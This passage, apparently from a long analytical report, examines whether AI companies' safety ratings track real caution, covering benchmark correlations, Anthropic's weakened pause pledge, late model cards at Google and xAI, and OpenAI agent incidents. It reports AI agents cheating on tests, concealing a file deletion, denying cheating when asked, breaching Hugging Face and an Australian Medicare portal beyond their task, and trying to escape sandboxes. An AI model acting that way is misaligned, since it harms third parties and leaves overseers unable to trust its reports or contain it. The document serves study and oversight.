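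The sample is a bigger problem for anyone applying the results to frontier developers. It ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to one of Mistral's largest open models. Frontier models are much closer together in capability, and that narrower range would probably weaken the correlations among them. The sample also had only 26 models. At that size, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.55, so the order of the middle rows in the table is uncertain.

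The correlations can't establish a cause either. Ren and colleagues found similar values when they used training compute instead of the capability score. This might mean that scale alone improves the results, but the companies that could afford more compute could also afford more safety staff, an ambiguity that also affects company ratings.

Later work with newer models found little connection between capability and how safely models behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models acting as agents chose harmful actions. The correlation between a model's Arena score and its safety was about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most vulnerable. Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most models ranked above it on Arena.

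Safety tests also often disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same kind of capability usually ranked models consistently, while those for the same kind of safety did not. The paper leaves open whether the safety benchmarks are badly built or whether qualities such as fairness have several parts that needn't improve together. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on benchmarks for AI agents and found a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22. In the strongest common pattern in the scores, resistance to hidden instructions rose with general capability, while refusal to carry out harmful tasks fell. That pattern changed when the researchers left out Meta's models, so they declined to infer a single underlying quality of safety.

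A grader can therefore make capable models look safer or more dangerous by choosing different tests. This choice has limited influence on the company ratings, because SaferAI uses no model tests, and in the AI Safety Index such tests matter mainly in one of the six domains, current harms. If the six domains count equally, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would still hold the first four places without that domain.

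### Capable models with poor safety results

In November 2025 the Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked, launched a dashboard that tests models for capability and risk. Its risk index averages scores from six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover help with dangerous biology questions, resistance to jailbreaks, overconfidence, false answers under pressure, deception in text-based scenarios, and harmful actions in text adventure games.

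The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both capability indexes, text and vision, but ninth on risk. Claude Opus 4.5, released a week later, ranked second on both capability indexes and was the safest model, with a score of 33.6. Capability alone can't explain why two models so close in capability were so far apart on safety. Several of the safety tests resemble ones that had low or negative correlations with capability in 2024, which made such a split more likely. Gemini's ninth place is also a rank among models, and one company can have several, so Google isn't necessarily ninth among developers.

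On 1 December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. It has reports on 78 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the test for success without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

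The table gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated, across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
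| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic had the best safety ratings and the most capable models, and their models also had the lowest cheating rates. There are at least two possible explanations: the two developers may have trained their models more carefully, or stronger models may cheat less because they can finish more of the tasks honestly. Comparing models only on tasks that none of them can finish would help distinguish these explanations.

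Open-weight models did worst on a different test, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, at 2.3%, with Claude models close behind. Because Google had the safest model on this test and the worst on another, an overall safety score for its models would depend heavily on how much each test counted.

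CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports researchers' view that China's adoption of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the United States. If the gap closes while these models remain as easy to manipulate as they are now, capability will become a poorer guide to how well a model resists manipulation.

The tracker has limits. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate, so small differences near the top may be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A model with a low rate in these scenarios may still cheat often elsewhere. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. All five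 cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that the tracker will lead developers to compete on safety as well as capability. Such competition would give careful companies more of the commercial advantage on which the customer explanation depends. Until now, buyers have had to rely mostly on the developers' own tests.

### Gaining rank by skipping tests

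Safety work also takes time, people and chips that a company could use to make its next model stronger. A developer that tests less can release sooner, and so rank higher. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that researchers told NPR the leading companies were too focused on the race to build stronger models while safety fell behind. Their concern is about the industry generally and doesn't show that any particular company gained its rank by skipping tests.

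xAI comes closest to an example, because Grok 4, the model that took it to second place on capability in July 2025, came out without the promised model card. But a missing card doesn't prove that xAI skipped the tests, and writing one would probably have delayed the launch by days rather than months.

Safety ratings and capability could be positively correlated even if safety work slows capability progress. Suppose money roughly determines how strong a company's models can be, and each company then decides how much of its time to spend on testing. Richer companies would be ahead on both safety and capability, but among companies with similar resources, those that tested less would tend to lead on capability. There is a hint of this pattern in the ratings, which correlate strongly with capability across all nine companies but negatively within the leading group on some dates.

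### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful case would be a developer whose models improved quickly while its safety staff stayed the same. If its rating still rose, graders would probably be rewarding capability or the paperwork that comes with it. An unchanged rating would suggest that the safety staff matter more.

Meta is the closest example so far, but it strengthened its safety policies while its models improved, so its higher grade could have several explanations. Across the eight companies in both editions, the correlation between capability gained and change in grade is 0.37, but this depends almost entirely on Meta, and without it the correlation is 0.04.

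Comparing models from the same developer would help separate the effect of capability on safety test results from the effect of the developer's methods. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both made by OpenAI and presumably had similar safety training. Astra is more capable, but their cheating rates are only 0.3 points apart, and both rates are well below those of every Gemini model in the table. This suggests that the low rates are due to OpenAI's methods rather than capability. Anthropic's and Google's results are less clear. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, so either a developer's methods can change a good deal between models or capability matters more than the OpenAI pair suggests.

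A company that cut its safety team but kept releasing stronger models would provide the opposite test. Its framework and policies would stay on its website, and a rating based mainly on documents might not change for a year. To notice the cut, graders would need to know how many people work on safety and how much computing power they get, and companies seldom publish either figure.

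## Anthropic in 2026: a weakened pause pledge and a withheld model

Anthropic made two decisions in 2026 that test whether safety ratings reflect caution. In February it dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, from general release. Anthropic's framework grade in the AI Safety Index rose after it dropped the pledge, and none of the index's 37 indicators measures the decision to withhold a model.

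### The pause commitment in version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's safety framework, begins by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ready, the company would respond in stages:

- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of protection, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network.
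- If those weren't enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
- Until its security was good enough, it would pause the training of any model that was at least as capable.

The pledge was narrower than its opening words suggest. Training could resume once security was adequate, even if the safeguards against misuse were not. Anthropic's executives judged whether the safeguards were good enough, and the company expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely. A footnote also let it lower its requirements if a rival had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protections. Still, an outsider could identify the circumstances in which Anthropic had promised to stop. The company also promised to write procedures for pausing training and to run exercises, so that it could stop if necessary.

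### Version 3.0 and the clauses on competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have required at least protection against theft by governments. Version 3.0 makes that level of protection a recommendation to the industry. Once a model reaches that capability, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, monitor its internal development closely and publish its findings.

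The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
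| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed those rivals' protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close rival with weak safeguards. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this the most likely situation and expects that Anthropic would go ahead. Keeping a promise to stop would also hurt Anthropic most in this situation, because the rival would take the customers and the lead.

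Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July. The revision most relevant to pausing is version 3.1, from April, which added that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances. In the resulting sentence, which appears in version 3.4 from July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a clarification of something already true. That seems right, since any company is free to pause whenever it likes, and so the sentence adds little.

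Anthropic also revised the threshold on which the promises to delay depend. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the historical comparison with one between the actual rate of progress and the rate without significant help from AI. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a doubled rate would mean:

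9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year

The threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that constant or slowing progress would not count as acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Its stated reason is that such a trend might well continue instead of speeding up. This is a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but it also means AI could do much of the work of AI research without triggering a promise to delay.

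Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced employees' access to the reports. Anthropic had promised unredacted copies to all staff with regular clearance, but it now has to share them with at least 200 employees. Everyone else with that clearance gets a lightly redacted version.

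### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do together. It says that if it paused development while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The company concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

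GovAI describes another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that it hadn't. Anthropic faced such a decision on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing that threshold, which version 3.0 removed, would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from models with harmful goals to acceptable levels.

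The timing looks bad but doesn't prove bad faith. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and under version 3.0 it must publish a broader risk report every three to six months. These reports cover some models that only its staff use and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

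GovAI's analysts disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the pledge but use the footnote to avoid pausing, which would tempt the company to understate its own contribution to the danger; or drop the pledge and say why. They preferred the third, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also noted that the company hadn't weakened any safeguard already in place.

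They still objected that a pause would have shown governments that a leading developer took the danger seriously. A report in which a developer calls the risk unacceptable while defending a launch, they argued, won't have the same effect. They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In their view, it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals without waiting for anyone else. They added that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic's argument implies, the company should be campaigning for it harder than it has.

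One critic, thezvi, goes further and argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Under the new policy, Anthropic decides whether its own safety argument is strong enough, and a company that wants to launch badly enough can always convince itself. He also fears that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to pause. Version 3.0 does omit the promise of exercises, as well as a promise to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protection.

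Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what it had promised. Version 2.2 allowed the board to change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the footnote had made every safeguard conditional in principle. But Anthropic didn't use the footnote, which applied only if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. By Anthropic's own account, the problem had not yet arisen when it withdrew the pledge. GovAI adds that many people took the pledge to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The critics are therefore more persuasive on this point, even if the old pledge was weaker than they had believed.

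### The framework grade before and after

A rater that highly valued the pause pledge should have marked Anthropic down for weakening it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published two months before the change, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for their safety frameworks. The next edition came out in July 2026.

| Company | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
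|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |

One reviewer for the July edition wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to reverse it. Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose by a step, and its overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66. Its lead over OpenAI grew from 0.36 to 0.38.

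The reviewers cared about pausing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. But the framework grade covers much more than pausing. Reviewers praised Anthropic's detailed definitions and thresholds, the officer responsible for the policy, the outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures, and the outside reviews of its risk reports. Some of this was new in version 3.0, so better reporting may have outweighed the lost promise to pause. Adding a new reviewer to the panel could also change the grade by one step.

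Arithmetic protected Anthropic's first place too. Each of the six domains counts for a sixth of the overall score, so to lose a lead of 0.38 through one domain alone, Anthropic's grade there would have had to fall by:

0.38 × 6 = 2.28 grade points

That would have lowered it from a B− (2.7) to 0.42, which is below a D−. Reviewers could have treated the lost pledge as a very serious failure and still left Anthropic in first place. SaferAI's weights leave even less room for a penalty, about 1.6 points out of 100.

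Anthropic lost trust among people who follow these policies closely when it weakened its pause pledge, but its rank was unaffected. A pledge is informative because withdrawing it harms the developer, and ratings therefore add little to that harm.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

Anthropic's rivals had similar clauses, which helps explain why its rank was secure. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies compared their risks with those of rival models, openly or by implication. The table describes the frameworks in force in October 2025.

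| Company | Role of rivals' models in the framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Might adjust its safeguards in a similar case, but only if overall risk does not rise meaningfully. It would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Might change its security levels if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
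| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers how much its model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers how much its model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None defined what would trigger or end a pause.

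The argument for such clauses is that one company's expensive safeguards may protect nobody if a terrorist can already get help from another company's model. Williams and colleagues accept this argument but doubt that a company could know whether a rival's model was as dangerous as its own, whether the rival's safeguards were weaker, and whether lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. Even a company's own models are hard to judge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

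The reasoning also requires a terrorist to know about the more dangerous model, to be able to switch to it easily, and to gain nothing from using two models together. For some risks it fails altogether. If a chatbot harms some of its users' mental health, a second careless chatbot will reach more people. And if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is:

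1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

This is almost double the risk from one. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

Standards could also slip without any company making an obviously bad decision. Suppose five companies revise their policies in turn, and each accepts 10% more risk than the one before. The fifth would then accept 61% more risk than the starting level. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the others follow to avoid a disadvantage.

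A ranking doesn't show either kind of decline. For example, three companies whose protections deserve 9, 7 and 5 out of 10 could each cite a fourth company at 2 to justify relaxing their own rules, and fall to 5, 4 and 3. Their average would drop from 7 to 4, but the order would stay the same, so the rank correlation between the old and new positions would be 1. Each company could still truthfully advertise its old place. The correlations between safety rank and capability rank would also be unchanged if every developer became half as careful.

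The Future of Life Institute tries to avoid this by grading against fixed standards, so its letter grades should fall when every company gets worse, even if their order doesn't change. But the average framework grade of the four companies in the earlier table, converted to grade points, rose from 2.05 in December to 2.18 in July. This is partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had introduced their competitor clauses before the December edition. Google DeepMind and Meta had also added material on other subjects, such as manipulation and how a model could cause harm. Reviewers who weighed these additions against the weaker promises could easily have arrived at a slightly higher grade.

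### The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, under the name Project Glasswing. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

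The restriction probably put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. It couldn't sell its strongest model to most customers until it released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, nine weeks later on 9 June. In early June its best public model was a little over three months of progress behind OpenAI's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also almost as strong as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index, so Anthropic could have argued that releasing its own model would add little to the danger. Its framework allowed that argument, but Anthropic chose not to rely on it.

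Selective access could also have served Anthropic's own interests. Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is memorable publicity for the company that made it. The chosen organisations got early use of a valuable tool and a reason to keep working with Anthropic. Limiting access would also have helped if the company lacked the chips to serve everyone, and it reduced the chance that Anthropic would be blamed for a major attack. The safety concern could still have been sincere, because a company can be worried about a model and also choose the most profitable way to restrict it.

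The way Anthropic later released Fable 5 is modest evidence that safety was a real motive. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which made the product worse for some customers. Anthropic would have had less need for such safeguards if it had waited only because of publicity or a shortage of chips. But outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up by waiting without knowing how much it could have sold in those nine weeks.

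The number of days on which customers couldn't use Anthropic's best model would be a poor substitute for that figure, because a grader using it would also credit the company for the US government's suspension of Fable 5.

### Indicators that could credit the restriction

A rating based on framework text would not reflect the decision. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed advanced hacking as a capability that needed investigation and said it would consider limiting access to models with that capability or releasing them in phases. Version 3.0 weakened the framework on this subject by removing the references to hacking. Six weeks later, Anthropic showed some restraint, acting much as the old text had described.

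The restriction came eight weeks before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, so its reviewers could have considered it. Several indicators come close to covering the restriction. One covers tests for dangerous capabilities, but a company can test a model thoroughly and still sell it. Another covers outside testing before public release, which isn't the same as giving partners a tool to fix their own software. A third covers whether leaders speak openly about catastrophic risks, so the announcement might count towards it. The indicator on safety incidents covers harm that has happened or nearly happened, and a successful restriction may leave no incident to record.

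Some reviewers may have rewarded the decision anyway, since they set their own weights. The institute's published highlights for Anthropic list a detailed framework, solid tests and openness about how its models should behave, but don't mention the decision. The institute discusses Mythos in its introduction as a sign of how capable AI has become.

Reviewers can credit a sacrifice when the index has an indicator for it. Concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The July edition of the index added an indicator on military use. One reviewer praised Anthropic's "good hard red lines" on matters such as domestic surveillance, while the panel criticised its other military work. A lost contract is also easier to grade than a delayed launch, because outsiders can see what the company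 gave up.

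## Missing safety reports and agent incidents at Google, xAI and OpenAI

Anyone can check whether a safety report was late, because the dates of a model's launch and its system card are public. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card in March 2025, and xAI did the same with Grok 4 that July. Neither delay had a clear effect on the company's ratings. OpenAI, which ranks second in the AI Safety Index, is harder to judge. By October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, which could reflect careless training, careful monitoring, or both.

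### Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three times Google had promised safety reports before the launch. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art. Each report was to include dangerous-capability evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Later that year Google accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar duty, and at Seoul in May 2024 it promised to be open about its risk assessments.

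The White House promise requires reports only for models beyond the current frontier. Google would have had difficulty arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was exempt, because it was advertising the model as its most capable yet and ahead on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, a critical newsletter article, points out that Google's announcement didn't contain the word "safety".

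Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It didn't say whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes that test frontier systems. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

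In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available, although the public could already use the preview version. A developer that considers itself obliged to report only once a model is generally available can therefore call an early version a preview and release it to the public before publishing a report.

Nolan and Kahn quote no deadline from any of the three promises, so Google could say that it kept them late rather than broke them. That is a weak defence, because people most need a safety report in the first weeks after a model's release, while they are deciding how far to trust it. OpenAI had also been late earlier that year, publishing the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

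SaferAI grades only the text of frameworks, so the delay couldn't affect Google's score there. In the AI Safety Index, Google has come third in every edition since July 2025, with a C in each of the last two. The published grades don't show whether reviewers marked it down for the delay.

A periodic index can also easily miss delays. The Future of Life Institute collects evidence about twice a year, so a three-week delay has roughly a 12% chance (3 weeks in 26) of still being under way on the day collection stops. Otherwise reviewers will find a model card in place, and can penalise the company only if someone has compared the card's publication date with the model's release date.

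### Grok 4 and the removed thresholds

xAI never signed the White House commitments. At Seoul, however, it had promised to disclose what its models could do and how it assessed their risks, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Eight days after the launch on 9 July, there was still no card, and xAI hadn't answered Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but these were fair questions, and outsiders had no way to answer them.

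xAI published Grok 4's model card in August, about six weeks after the launch, together with the final version of its safety framework. Stein-Perlman's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) describes the card as the company's first. According to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), xAI only then announced that Grok 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and needed safeguards. xAI may have had filters running since July, but for six weeks it sold the model without telling the public that the model's safety might depend on them. This delay was more serious than Google's, because Google maintained that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked such capabilities, although Stein-Perlman thinks it didn't show this convincingly.

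xAI had also changed its framework. The draft of 20 February 2025 listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, with an example limit for each (xAI, 2025). Safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits.

| Test | Subject | Example limit | Comparison score in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best models 35.4% |
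| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge useful for biological weapons | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing laboratory protocols | 50% | Human experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 20% | Experts 38.4% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking challenges | 30% | Best models 35% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

Existing models had already exceeded the limit on four of the six tests. To meet those limits, xAI would have had to build a stronger model that scored lower than existing ones, presumably by training it to refuse or by filtering its answers. The limits were demanding, but xAI never adopted them. It labelled them as examples and applied the draft only to future models "not currently in development". Under the draft, xAI could still release a model that exceeded a limit if the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks.

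xAI promised an updated version within three months and took six. In the final text, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) kept five of the six tests but set no limit on any of them. It also dropped four example limits on a model's values, such as how much it cares about gaining power. Two numerical limits remain, and both concern behaviour. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure.

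There is a reasonable case for limiting answers instead of knowledge. A hospital researcher may need a model that understands virology, and the danger comes from what it tells the wrong person. But 1 in 20 is a generous allowance. If a model answers 4% of restricted questions and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts gets at least one answer with probability:

1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%

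Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses once will often refuse again, but an attacker who finds wording that works can keep using it. Stein-Perlman objects to the other limit, saying MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

xAI also wrote in the August framework that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. A week later, Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. Stein-Perlman argues that the two statements don't fit together, because an outside group can often bribe or hack an insider.

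xAI's ratings didn't follow these events closely. In December 2025, five months after Grok 4, it held fourth place in the AI Safety Index with a D. Its paperwork then improved. xAI (2025) published a new framework at the end of December to comply with California's law, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) followed in April, with tests on weapons, hacking and manipulation. Three months later its grade fell to an F. The Future of Life Institute found that no procedure linked a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

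Some of that drop may be because xAI didn't answer the survey. Still, its grade fell as its documents became more complete, which is mildly encouraging evidence that the reviewers weren't just counting documents.

### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face, trying to improve their results on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then reviewed its records of earlier training and testing. On 16 September it published six reports of misbehaviour and a voluntary policy on disclosing more, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that there were 19 cases by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The agents generally ignored the limits of their task to complete it, for example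 by bypassing access controls or using resources nobody had given them.

One of these agents got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. It used the public reporting page to run its own instructions on the server, without a password or private account, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a blog that draws on the Guardian's reporting. The agent reached both public and non-public files, Coker (2026) writes in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

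OpenAI notified the Australian government of the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to detect the breach for about 58 days, until mid-August, and the company then took about 26 more days to report it. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

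The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses released emails and texts to describe delays by his own officials. Staff read the email on 11 September, told the national cyber agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

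The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, 15 days before the breach. In that edition, OpenAI led the risk assessment domain because it ran broad tests and used outside testers. None of the six indicators in that domain covers whether a company can keep a model contained while testing it. An indicator in the existential safety domain comes closer, since it covers controls on models that a company uses internally. OpenAI's D+ in that domain is consistent with the breach, but Anthropic got the same grade and every other company did worse, so the grade gave little reason to expect a breach at OpenAI in particular.

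In September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). A pause delays a frontier developer's work more than reporting does, so this is some evidence of caution, although it came after the damage.

### Why a count of incidents can mislead

The number of cases a company publishes depends on much more than how its models behave:

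published cases = agent runs × incidents per run × share found × share published

Suppose two companies each run their agents a million times. The first company's agents seriously misbehave 20 times, and it catches and publishes 95% of these cases, so the public sees 19. The second company's agents seriously misbehave 200 times, but nobody checks the logs, so the public sees none and the company looks safer despite having ten times as many incidents.

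The same problem affects trends. If a company cuts its incidents from 100 to 50 while raising the share it finds from 19% to 80%, its published count rises from 19 to 40. This could well happen at OpenAI, since Forlini reports that the company has extended its monitoring to all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. More reported cases next year might therefore mean better monitoring, worse agents, or both.

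METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, shows how uneven disclosure is. It contains 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions. METR found 24 of them in public documents, with 21 in Anthropic's system cards, 3 in an OpenAI blog post, and none from Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic, which has the best safety rating, probably has the most public cases because it describes its incidents in enough detail to catalogue, not because its models behave worst. METR adds that none of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine checks could have caught every case. A developer that runs many agents and reports no such incidents probably either isn't looking very hard for them or isn't disclosing them.

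OpenAI's 19 cases are a small selection. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, some from the real world and some from internal testing, which was partly designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most had caused no known harm. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate produces many incidents. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 tasks it couldn't complete without escaping its sandbox, a closed test environment, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts, so the rate is more informative than the total.

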